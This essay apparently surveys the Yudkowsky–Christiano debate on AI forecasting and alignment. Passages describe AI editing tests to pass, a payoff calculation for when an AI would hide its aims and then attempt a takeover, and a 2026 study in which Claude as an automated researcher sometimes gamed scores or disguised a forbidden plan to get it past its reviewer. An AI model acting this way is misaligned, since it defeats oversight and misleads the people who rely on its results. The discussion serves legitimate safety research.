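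Recent experience with AI also seemed to favour extrapolating trends. Language models had kept improving as researchers made them larger, without any new theory of intelligence. When Yudkowsky resumed his discussion with Ngo in October 2021, he granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, Christiano's former manager. Yudkowsky considered that view close to Christiano's.

Yudkowsky, however, suspected that trends look more reliable in hindsight than they were, because someone can search a thousand graphs for one that led smoothly to the present. He did not remember people in earlier decades using those graphs to predict what AI would be like in 2020. Cotra's forecast is a useful test of this objection because she stated in advance which quantities she was extrapolating.

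### Biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra wrote a draft report for Open Philanthropy on when to expect "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when someone would be able to afford it. The report became known as "biological anchors" because its estimates start from biology.

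Its main calculation begins with the computation a human brain performs. Cotra used this to estimate the size of a neural network that might match the brain, and then estimated how much training the network would need. Yudkowsky's essay gives figures of 10¹⁶ operations per second and 10¹³ rounds of training. If each round covers one second of activity, the total is

10¹⁶ × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ operations.

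Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations, a million times fewer. If the network has to learn from tasks that last an hour rather than a second, the total rises by another factor of 3,600. Cotra considered tasks lasting from seconds to years because nobody knew how far ahead an AI would have to plan. She also considered other anchors, including all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution, and gave each a weight.

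The date then depends on how fast the available computation grows. Companies spend more each year, chips get cheaper, and better algorithms get more out of the same chips. According to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's review of the dispute, Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky's attack appeared in December 2021 as a fictional dialogue with earlier forecasters. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on the computing power available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first of these. Yudkowsky thought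 Cotra had repeated the mistake with a different biological quantity.

He compared this to forecasting AGI from power consumption. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy differently, and he expected the same to be true of computation.

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky calculated that, at this rate, algorithms would have become only about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. The methods of 2006 should then be able to match any AI of 2021 if given 50 times as much computing power, which he did not believe. In 2007 the leading entry in a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings combined 107 small models, because nobody knew how to get much better results from one larger model. He expected the builders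 of AGI to find a different route again, rather than a more efficient version of the one Cotra described.

Yudkowsky also noticed that her median was about thirty years away. According to a joke known as Platt's law, forecasters always put strong AI thirty years in the future.

Karnofsky replied on 23 December. According to MIRI's index of the conversations, he argued that the report gave a soft upper limit and did not assume that AGI would come from existing methods. If an expensive route becomes affordable by 2052, somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one by then. He also thought Moravec's forecast looked good for a prediction made decades ahead. It was much closer than the common view at the time, that AI was too remote to think about.

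Karnofsky would have taken even a forecast based on electricity seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, and had roughly matched an insect's abilities when it used about as much power as one. He thought AI had this kind of record with computation but not with electricity.

An upper limit is useful only if the expensive method it assumes would work, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3, with about the abilities people might expect of GPT-4.

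### How the forecast looks now

Alexander returned to the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He found that most of Cotra's unusual assumptions had held up. AI had improved largely because companies built enormous data centres, and her estimates of how fast their spending would grow and computation would become cheaper were close. But a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible to him, and in 2022 Cotra had already moved her median to 2040.

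The biggest error was in how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, with efficiency growing about 30% a year, because she thought progress towards transformative AI might be harder. She warned that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Later data suggest that the efficiency of algorithms tripled each year. Over ten years, tripling annually multiplies efficiency by about 59,000, compared with about 14 for growth of 30% a year.

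With all the factors combined, Cotra's figures implied that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold each year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. If AGI needs a trillion times as much effective computation as GPT-3 had, closing the gap takes about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of Cotra's model and got an AGI arrival date of 2030.

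Alexander concluded that the method had worked better than Yudkowsky expected. No new approach had replaced deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and measures of progress had mostly followed predictable curves. But Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come sooner than Cotra's median, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found something better, and Alexander thought this reasoning was basically right. Yudkowsky had also identified the weakest part of the calculation, although he expected the improvements to be too different in kind to measure on one scale.

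The comparison is still provisional, because the revised date of 2030 is also an extrapolation. But the case shows that a forecast can follow the right trends and still miss by decades because it got one rate badly wrong. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now considers typical, partly because it understated the uncertainty in rates like this one.

### The olympiad bet

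The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which school students try to solve six difficult problems. In November 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of meeting a public challenge to win gold there by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out both men's predictions.

Christiano gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad would perform well enough for a gold medal under the contest's time limits. He emailed Yudkowsky about his answer, got no further revision, and counted it as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years, with a rule for choosing the problem in advance. A silver or bronze medal would not count for either man. They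 staked only their credit as forecasters, not money.

The terms left some room for argument. Christiano clarified the deadline in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while the later terms required an AI built before the olympiad. He had also objected to the original challenge's rule that the AI's code had to be public before the contest began.

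An AI reached the silver standard in 2024. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level performances by systems that solved five of the six problems, all but the last and hardest. The market was to resolve "yes" if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged success, and it did so after Christiano confirmed the result.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of this result on someone who had considered the two men equally reliable. She multiplies her odds by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened:

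(1/1) × (0.16/0.08) = 2/1.

Her probability that Yudkowsky is the better forecaster rises from 50% to about 67%. If no AI had won gold, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.84/0.92, and the probability would have fallen to about 48%. Someone who had been 90% confident that Christiano was the better forecaster would still be about 82% confident after the gold.

Even this change is too large for judging which style of reasoning works better. Christiano said the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field in which he had never worked. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and companies had invested little in proving theorems. If there is only a one in four chance that the two estimates reflect the two styles, and both styles would otherwise give 12%, the probabilities become 13% and 11%. The result then raises the chance that the style with the higher estimate works better from 50% to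 only about 54%.

The result was more informative about AI than about the two forecasters. Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He expected smaller changes if the hardest problems remained unsolved, which they did.

### Why they found so few bets

Christiano offered to bet on almost any event Yudkowsky named, preferably one about AI. Yudkowsky found it hard to name one. He said that whenever he tried, he was told that Christiano's forecasts were about conditions too different from the present. He also had few strong expectations about the years before AGI. Even on the olympiad, he gave a gold medal only a 16% chance.

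Yudkowsky had suggested some events that he considered more likely on Christiano's view than on his own:

- Ordinary programmers earn $10 million a year.
- Some company spends $10 trillion on training one AI model.
- The world economy doubles within four years before the world ends.

Christiano did not expect many programmers to earn that much. He also thought $10 trillion training runs would come only after people had already faced the danger from AI. He was willing to bet on economic growth, but had trouble finding a time when Yudkowsky could collect before the end of the world. They also looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, so that Yudkowsky could make a bold prediction too. They found no clear case that would be settled in time.

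A change in the causes of a trend could distinguish the two styles. For example, when AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI, an extrapolator would extend the existing curve, perhaps allowing for faster research. A theorist should be able to say beforehand where the curve will break and what the systems will do then. If the theorist gave such a break a 50% chance, the extrapolator gave it 2%, and it happened, even odds between them would become 25 to 1 in the theorist's favour. If it didn't happen, the odds would become about 2 to 1 in the extrapolator's favour.

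## Whether trial and error and AI help can solve alignment in time

In June 2022 Yudkowsky argued that once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, people won't be able to learn from a failed attempt at alignment and try again. Christiano replied the same month. They disagreed about how much researchers can learn from failures that kill nobody, and about whether AI can do much of the alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use.

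### The first critical try

Yudkowsky (2022) argued in *AGI Ruin* that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time a system operates at a level where a misaligned one would kill everybody. Examples include a system that can design self-replicating microscopic machines and has permission to build them, and one that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Researchers can experiment on weaker systems beforehand, but they can't learn from a failure at this level because it would kill them too.

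Yudkowsky thought that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas for alignment worked. He compared the situation to the early decades of neural networks, when most networks used a fragile function called the sigmoid. Researchers later adopted a much simpler function, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and it worked far better. He thought alignment might have equally simple solutions, but expected people to make the first critical try before finding them.

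In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agreed that the first critical try has to succeed. But he thought Yudkowsky often treated this as meaning that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, unmet standards for understanding networks, and unanswered theoretical questions. They could work on all of these by ordinary trial and error.

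Christiano worried more that nothing would force developers to do this work. If a bridge keeps falling down, its builders have to find out why before they can sell another. But a company can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so it may build AGI anyway. He thought this made the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder for scientists. One commenter doubted that companies could ignore alignment for so long, since nobody can sell an AI that runs a power grid if it keeps doing unsafe things.

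### Failures that stay hidden

Yudkowsky had already answered this in his list, arguing that many of the worst problems will not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. Suppose a company trains an AI to maintain its software and rewards it whenever the automated tests pass. Even a weak system can learn to edit the tests and leave the faults in place. If it does, the engineers notice when customers complain, correct the training and try again.

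Now suppose the AI would prefer to take control of the company's computers. Success is worth 100 to it, getting caught costs it 10, and carrying on as usual is worth 0. If *p* is its chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile only when

100*p* > 10(1 − *p*),

which means *p* must be above about 9%. A system with a 1% chance and one with a 5% chance both keep working, and their records look the same as a loyal system's. If getting caught costs 900 instead of 10, the system waits until its chance is above 90%.

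If AI systems try to take control while their chances are still poor, early attempts will usually fail and give people a warning. If they wait until their chances are good, the first attempt will probably succeed. Yudkowsky expected something like the second case, because a system that is still improving can wait another month if that raises its chances. Engineers could stage a false opportunity to take control and train a weaker system not to take it, but he thought this would produce only local patches that a superintelligence would break.

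He also gave a rough estimate of how many problems researchers would miss. If about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence appear later than the problem of systems deceiving their operators, then that half will first appear in systems that already deceive people. To study those problems early, researchers would have to foresee all of them, reproduce them in weaker systems, and find solutions that still worked on superintelligence.

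Christiano found this argument misleading. He argued that researchers can study deception in advance too, and that if they fail to solve it, it will kill them regardless of any other problems. If they solve it, they can move on to those problems. He also saw no reason to expect a sudden step from safe systems to dangerous ones, because developers would keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increased. His answer is therefore stronger if progress is gradual.

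Another commenter took a position between the two, arguing that learning everything possible from experiments might prevent only the embarrassing failures. An unforeseen failure could still occur at any time after AI became dangerous, so the risk would depend on how long the dangerous period lasted. If the chance of a fatal surprise is 5% a year, for example, it is about 10% over two years and 40% over ten. The commenter thought the period might end when automated research assistants solved alignment.

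### AI as a research assistant

Christiano believed that AI would soon be able to suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose changes. He expected it to make small contributions of this kind well before it could double the pace of AI research, and to greatly speed up alignment research as well by the time it reached that point. He thought AI would probably become superhuman at research before persuasion, because developers would train it mainly for research. Without that focus, a system with a human-like mix of abilities might become superhuman at both at about the same time.

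He granted that this would not make the problem go away. Suppose that without AI help, alignment would take 12 years and a catastrophically dangerous AI would take 8. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, they take 6 years and 4 years, and alignment still comes too late. If AI makes alignment research four times as fast and other AI research twice as fast, alignment takes 3 years and is ready a year before the dangerous AI.

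Christiano originally went further in his post, predicting that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it had a superhuman understanding of most of the world, because it would be fast and cheap. A commenter objected that this was a very high bar, and Christiano agreed that the claim was incorrect. He struck out the phrase and wrote that AI might still contribute a lot compared with people, but people would probably have plenty to add while AI remained worse than them in many ways.

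Any work left to people limits how much AI can speed up a research programme. If AI does 90% of a ten-year programme almost instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their usual pace, the programme still takes a year. People might, for example, have to check the AI's results themselves.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Yudkowsky denied that people could do this checking. He argued that a smarter AI's plan will rely on facts about the world that they don't know, so they cannot work out all its effects. He wrote that people in the thirteenth century could study the correct design of an air conditioner and still not see why the air comes out cold. He was discussing how an AI might manipulate human minds, but the comparison fits any design that relies on unfamiliar science.

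He thought people could not reliably judge even alignment research done by humans. In his view, most researchers chose problems on which they could appear to succeed, and the field had no way to recognise real progress. He expected a billion dollars of funding to produce mostly work of little value, because funders could not tell good work from bad either.

Christiano replied that in research and development, checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". People who could never have invented a good method can often see that it works. In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one participant made the narrower point that recognising a good proposal can be hard, but still easier than producing one. Another thought that alignment might be closer to philosophy than to mathematics because its concepts are vague, which would make proposals harder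 to evaluate. The discussion also includes a warning that if checking proposals is no easier than producing them, people are in trouble even without AI help, because they will struggle to convince anyone to adopt a good proposal that a human wrote.

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 alignment proposals and 10 of them are sound. Reviewers accept nine of the sound proposals and about 50 (5%) of the 990 unsound ones. Only about 15% of the proposals they accept are sound, although they judged 95% of all the proposals correctly. Stricter reviewers might accept three sound proposals and one unsound one, so 75% of what they accept would be sound. Rejecting the other seven sound proposals does little harm, because the AI can write more.

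This arithmetic favours Christiano as long as the reviewers' error rate stays low. Yudkowsky objects that the rate won't stay low, because an AI trained to get proposals accepted will look for unsound ones that the reviewers cannot tell from sound ones.

How serious this is may depend on the kind of research. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that a lot of alignment research is like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, but that other kinds may be much harder to judge. A reply to the essay objects that normal science also depends on conceptual work that experiments do not check. Researchers may run a careful experiment and be wrong about what they measured. For example, a test meant to measure honesty might measure only whether a model recognises a trick question.

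### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested AI help on research whose results are easy to measure. The team, from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model work as an automated researcher and try to reduce ten known failures in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), power seeking, and cheating on a task to earn reward.

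Five copies of Claude worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the research literature, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. The copy then had about 30 minutes on one processor to train the small model. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

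The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the results of the tests using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. With two tests, closing 90% of one gap and 10% of the other gives √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%.

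For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test Claude had not seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations the researchers used as a further check.

Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety. The human ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting Claude from a human idea did not improve its results.

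The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing how it performed, whereas the best automated result was the highest of roughly 150 scored attempts. Taking the highest of so many scores would give the automated method some advantage through luck even if the methods were equally good. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have done better with more time and resources. The researchers suggest that people choose or build the tests, AI finds promising methods, and people refine them. This is close to Christiano's corrected claim, since people still have important work to do.

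A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases Claude had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others it copied the format of a test into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from these attempts. However, the figure covers only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the researchers say that their systems were not trying hard to avoid detection, as the systems in Yudkowsky's argument would.

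The study is good evidence that AI can speed up trial and error on failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose such failures and contrasted them with problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, where people cannot easily tell whether a solution works. An automated researcher has no score to improve if nobody has a test for the failure. This would be true of the system that waits for a good chance to take control, because it behaves well in every test until then.

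Christiano's hope also requires systems that people already trust to help align more capable ones. Chen and colleagues tried a small version of this by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on improving an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best set raised the early version's score on an automated audit of the ten failures to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Because the audit scores were used to determine which data worked, the experiment did not test whether a weaker system can judge a stronger one's research. The 2025 proof about debate between a prover and an estimator addresses checking by a limited judge, but it involved no trained models.

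The researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also expect some harder failures to appear only when AI works independently for days, so each experiment will take much longer than 30 minutes. Alignment might then improve more slowly than general ability, for which feedback is easier to get.

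## What each side had conceded by the end of 2022

In the summer of 2022, Yudkowsky, Christiano, Soares and a group at DeepMind each published an overview of the arguments about alignment. The June exchange about trial and error came from two of these. Together, the four overviews show how much the two sides agreed on by then.

### The statements of summer 2022

Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" has 43 numbered points. The first nine are about strategy, for example that the world can't simply decide not to build AGI. The next 27 are about technical problems, such as the lack of any reliable signal that a system's output is aligned. In the last seven, he criticises the alignment field and the world's response to the danger. He claims in one of these that reading the list can't make anyone a core alignment researcher, because such a person would have been able to write it.

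Christiano's reply of 19 June, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, and gives little argument for most of the disagreements. He thought Yudkowsky raised many good considerations but made claims much stronger than his arguments supported. He also disagreed that nobody else could have written such a list. He said ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge described at least ten difficulties that were as serious as the 20 or so technical ones in "AGI Ruin", and that about half of the ten were not in Yudkowsky's list. One is that a bad action may have no consequences people can recognise for many years, and by then the world may be too complicated for them to judge.

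In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, published on 12 July, Soares asked whether the main research programmes addressed the sharp left turn, his prediction that abilities will suddenly generalise much further than alignment. He wrote most of the post as conversations with imaginary versions of other researchers and warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of those researchers.

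One plan was to train AI to be truthful, so that people could ask it whether it was plotting against them. Soares replied that nobody knew how to make an AGI keep pursuing even a simple physical goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, and that truth is much harder to define than diamond. The researcher Eric Drexler proposed dividing AI into narrow services, each too limited to be dangerous. Soares expected the services either to be too weak to matter or to include an AGI, which would still pose the whole alignment problem.

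Soares was kinder to Wentworth, who suspected that concepts have a common mathematical form that people could use to understand an AGI's thinking. He doubted this, but said that success would solve a large part of the problem. He also approved of the theoretical work of Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, which MIRI supported, but estimated that it would take a century at the pace of the previous decade.

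In August, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team gave their views on all 43 of Yudkowsky's points in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They agreed most on nine points, including that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over and that training on an objective doesn't ensure that a system pursues it. They disagreed most with four, including the claims that someone must perform a pivotal act and that a world likely to survive would already have a plan. They were most divided on 16, including whether the world could cooperate to avoid AGI and whether abilities generalise further than alignment.

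The ratings are hard to interpret because people often accepted a point as stated but disagreed about how much danger it implied. For example, the team largely agreed that accepting correction is unnatural for a system that reasons purely about consequences. But one respondent doubted that every system tends towards such reasoning, and another thought people could avoid building one that went too far in that direction. The survey's organisers later thought they should have asked for separate scores for whether each statement was true and what it implied for the risk.

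### The agreements that mattered most

Christiano agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup that people would have little opportunity to resist. He thought catastrophically risky systems could arrive soon, possibly without any earlier warning clear enough to persuade everyone. Once AI had a large effect on the world, he expected it to transform the world beyond recognition within years, or possibly months.

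Several of the points he agreed with are about training, so they apply directly to prosaic alignment. He thought there was probably no reward signal that people would want an arbitrarily intelligent system to maximise, and he was most hopeful about signals that become smarter along with the system. He also agreed that, at some level of ability, systems with very different goals would all do well in training because good performance would protect their influence.

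Christiano accepted that a system learns how the world works more reliably than it learns to be nice. If engineers trained a system to imitate letters written by a kind person, he thought it would more likely learn to predict whatever produced the letters than learn to be kind in general.

Most of these agreements were not new, since Christiano's work on eliciting latent knowledge had started from similar worries. In his reply, he accepted much of MIRI's account of how training goes wrong but still thought that research on existing methods might succeed.

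Christiano called the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argued that aligned systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and using up opportunities for rapid growth that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit. He also argued that a laboratory powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could dictate a new world order, and that governments would see it as a threat to their existence. He thought ordinary political persuasion was unlikely to succeed, but he gave it a much better chance than Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving.

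### The gap in numbers

In 2019 Christiano told AI Impacts that he put the risk at about 10%, using a slightly narrow definition, and higher if AI came soon. His later estimate was about 20%. Yudkowsky thought catastrophe was nearly certain. In a comment on Christiano's reply, he described his public message as "everybody's dead".

If near-certainty means 99%, Christiano put the odds of survival at 4 to 1 and Yudkowsky put them at 1 to 99, a difference of almost 400 times. Research that doubled these odds would raise Christiano's estimate from 80% to about 89% and Yudkowsky's from 1% to about 2%. Both thought that people who see little hope should try to improve the odds in this way, rather than assume that alignment is easy.

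Christiano thought a 10% risk of catastrophe was already enough to justify the work. He guessed that much better preparation might reduce the risk to 5%, and that one additional person could easily contribute a thousandth of that reduction, lowering the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 20,000.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares denied that he considered alignment extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. In July he called it "normally hard" and complained that almost nobody was working on the central part, a different reason for pessimism than many people assumed he had. He said he would be more hopeful if 200 people were pursuing 100 largely independent programmes, each of which would solve the problem if it succeeded. For example, if each programme had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 87%, compared with 10% for five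 programmes.

### Concessions from 2016 to 2022

The table separates changes of mind from restatements of existing views and from courtesies, which praise the other side's work without withdrawing an objection.

| Date | Who | What they granted | What they did not grant | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | AGI might come from machine learning, and this deserved half its research team | That people could align it without new insight | Change |
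| November 2016 | Christiano | If prosaic AGI arrived the next day, nobody would know how to align it | That research could not change this | Restatement |
| May 2018 | Christiano | Exact imitation of people was implausible, so safety depended on two open problems | That either problem was hopeless | Restatement |
| May 2018 | Christiano | Large collections of predictors looked unpromising | That other ways of checking systems would fail | Change |
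| May 2018 | Yudkowsky | The idea of trustworthy imitation might one day prove vital | That Christiano's scheme could produce an aligned AGI | Courtesy |
| By 2019 | MIRI's researchers, as Christiano told it | A lot on outer alignment | That his proposals removed the core difficulty | Change, reported second-hand |
| 2020 | Christiano | Progress on splitting up difficult work was much slower than he had hoped | That the approach was wrong | Change |
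| Late 2020 | Barnes and Christiano | Their result about very strong debaters would not apply to real ones | That a judge could trust no argument at all | Change |
| December 2020 | Soares | MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent had largely failed | That other people's proposals would work | Change |
| September 2021 | Ngo | AI was more dangerous than he had thought | That Yudkowsky's argument about consequentialism was convincing | Change |
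| October 2021 | Yudkowsky | GPT-3 was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's | That more layers of the same kind would lead to AGI | Small change |
| Late 2021 | Yudkowsky | EfficientZero was weaker evidence against Christiano than he had said | That progress would be gradual | Small change |
| November 2021 | Shah | Plans that change the world require consequentialist reasoning | That this reasoning would almost certainly serve a bad goal | Restatement |
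| June 2022 | Christiano | The first critical try has to succeed | That people can learn nothing from earlier failures | Restatement |
| June 2022 | Christiano | AI probably won't make human alignment work obsolete while it is worse than people in many ways | That its help will be small | Change |
| June 2022 | Christiano | Humanity was less likely to rise to the challenge than he had thought in 2019, partly because of its response to COVID | That a pivotal act was more realistic than policy | Change |
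| July 2022 | Soares | More research programmes addressed the hard problems than he had expected | That most of the field was working on them | Small change |

Researchers mostly changed their minds about their own work or forecasts. Christiano and Soares each lost confidence in particular projects of their own but gained little confidence in the other's. Ngo moved furthest towards the other side, but he had never been a defender of Christiano's programme.

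### Questions they left open

The last of the 2021 conversations, between Shah and Yudkowsky, left three main questions unresolved:

- Why would training give a capable system a catastrophic goal?
- Would a willingness to accept correction carry over to unfamiliar tasks as well as problem-solving does?
- Would partial safety measures still work on systems powerful enough to end the period of greatest risk?

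The DeepMind team's list of cruxes covers similar questions. It also includes whether people will know how capable their models are, whether AI will become useful for alignment before it becomes good at deception, and how much more an aligned system will cost than an unaligned one.

A later review of the DeepMind survey provisionally concluded that AI systems' skill at deception seemed to lag a little behind their usefulness for alignment, and that language models seemed surprisingly unlike consequentialists, given their ability. The review was also more optimistic about international cooperation. The team had not repeated the survey, so these were one person's impressions.

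### Kosoy's review

Kosoy reviewed Christiano's reply from the theoretical side. She traced his disagreements with Yudkowsky to differing views on how suddenly AI will progress, how promising existing methods are, and what standards of argument people should use.

She thought human minds had several important properties that current AI lacked, and that each would require a new idea. This made her expect progress in bursts, but also a later arrival of AGI than either man did. She suggested that self-improvement could produce a burst without any jump in ability. Christiano had modelled progress with a curve that grows faster as it rises,

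d*x*/d*t* = *kx*²,

where *x* is the level of AI and *k* sets the pace. The curve is smooth but reaches infinity at a finite time. Suppose current methods would reach that point in year 20. New methods designed for self-improvement start lower but have a *k* four times as large, and they catch up in year 8. Ability doesn't jump at that moment, but it starts to grow four times as fast, and the new curve reaches infinity in year 11.

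Kosoy also doubted that people could safely divide difficult thinking into small pieces. A reader can check one step of a formal proof because she already knows the rules, but to check a step of an informal argument she may first need to learn a new way of thinking, which she can't learn from one piece of the argument. A simple version of this problem had come up in Ought's experiment with film reviews.

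Kosoy objected that imitation rewards a system for copying unimportant details. Training a model to predict an expert's answers penalizes a wrong spelling as much as an equally improbable factual mistake. She therefore expected a system trained directly on the task to need far fewer resources than an imitator. Engineers can follow imitation with reinforcement learning, but the resulting system is no longer a copy of a person, so it loses the safety that imitation was supposed to provide.

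Kosoy sympathized with Christiano on the standards of argument. She agreed that Yudkowsky often made confident claims with only vague support, and that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Ngo had made a related criticism in a comment on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, saying that if Yudkowsky understood his own ideas well enough to justify such confidence, he would have found them easier to explain. But Kosoy thought both men's uncertainty was itself a reason for alarm, since surprises usually hurt a project with a narrow target. She wanted people to stop advancing AI and study the systems they already had.

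Yudkowsky objected to her description of him as expecting to solve the problem on paper. He wrote that neither theory nor experiments on weak, safe systems would be enough, and that humanity should "back off and augment intelligence before proceeding". Kosoy asked how people with augmented intelligence would solve alignment. Yudkowsky answered that they could do it however they liked, once they had stopped counting on things that sometimes don't work. This is a considerable change from MIRI's original case, which was that present-day researchers would develop the theory before anyone built AGI.

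### Later reassessments

Soares also became less hopeful about research and more willing to rely on politics. In July 2022, he wrote that good enough global coordination would save humanity, but that it couldn't be done and people would still need technical solutions. But he encouraged others to prove him wrong. His 2025 book with Yudkowsky called for an international halt to developing superintelligence. The book kept the central argument about how training goes wrong, so he had mainly changed his mind about what people should do.

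Christiano had asked Yudkowsky for predictions that would test his intuitions. In September 2022, Yudkowsky posted a question on the prediction market Manifold about whether, by the end of 2026, people would understand some useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been new to researchers in 2006. According to a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, an assessment of Yudkowsky's list, his trades brought the probability down to 25%. He may have been pessimistic about transparency tools, or he may have expected the patterns to be simple and already familiar.

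The 2026 assessment criticises Yudkowsky's claim that a system trained to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. AI companies spend billions of dollars training particular skills, and those skills improve much faster than others. A commenter replied that companies still can't push one skill far ahead without improving the rest, and that models remain weak at the conceptual research that alignment needs. Both observations are compatible with Yudkowsky's claim about very capable systems, but uneven progress makes it more plausible that people can get useful help from AI before it is good at everything.

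Christiano seems to have become less confident that takeoff will be slow. Another commenter, who said he had just spoken to him, reported that Christiano now put the chance of a slow takeoff at 40%, down from about 70%. A change in this direction is unsurprising after the olympiad result. Christiano defines slow takeoff by the growth of the economy, so this second-hand report does not show that he now expects a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

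Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has kept the position he took in 2021. He told Wiblin that there was "no particularly compelling argument" that AI would acquire catastrophic goals by default, but he thought the arguments made the danger plausible enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it.
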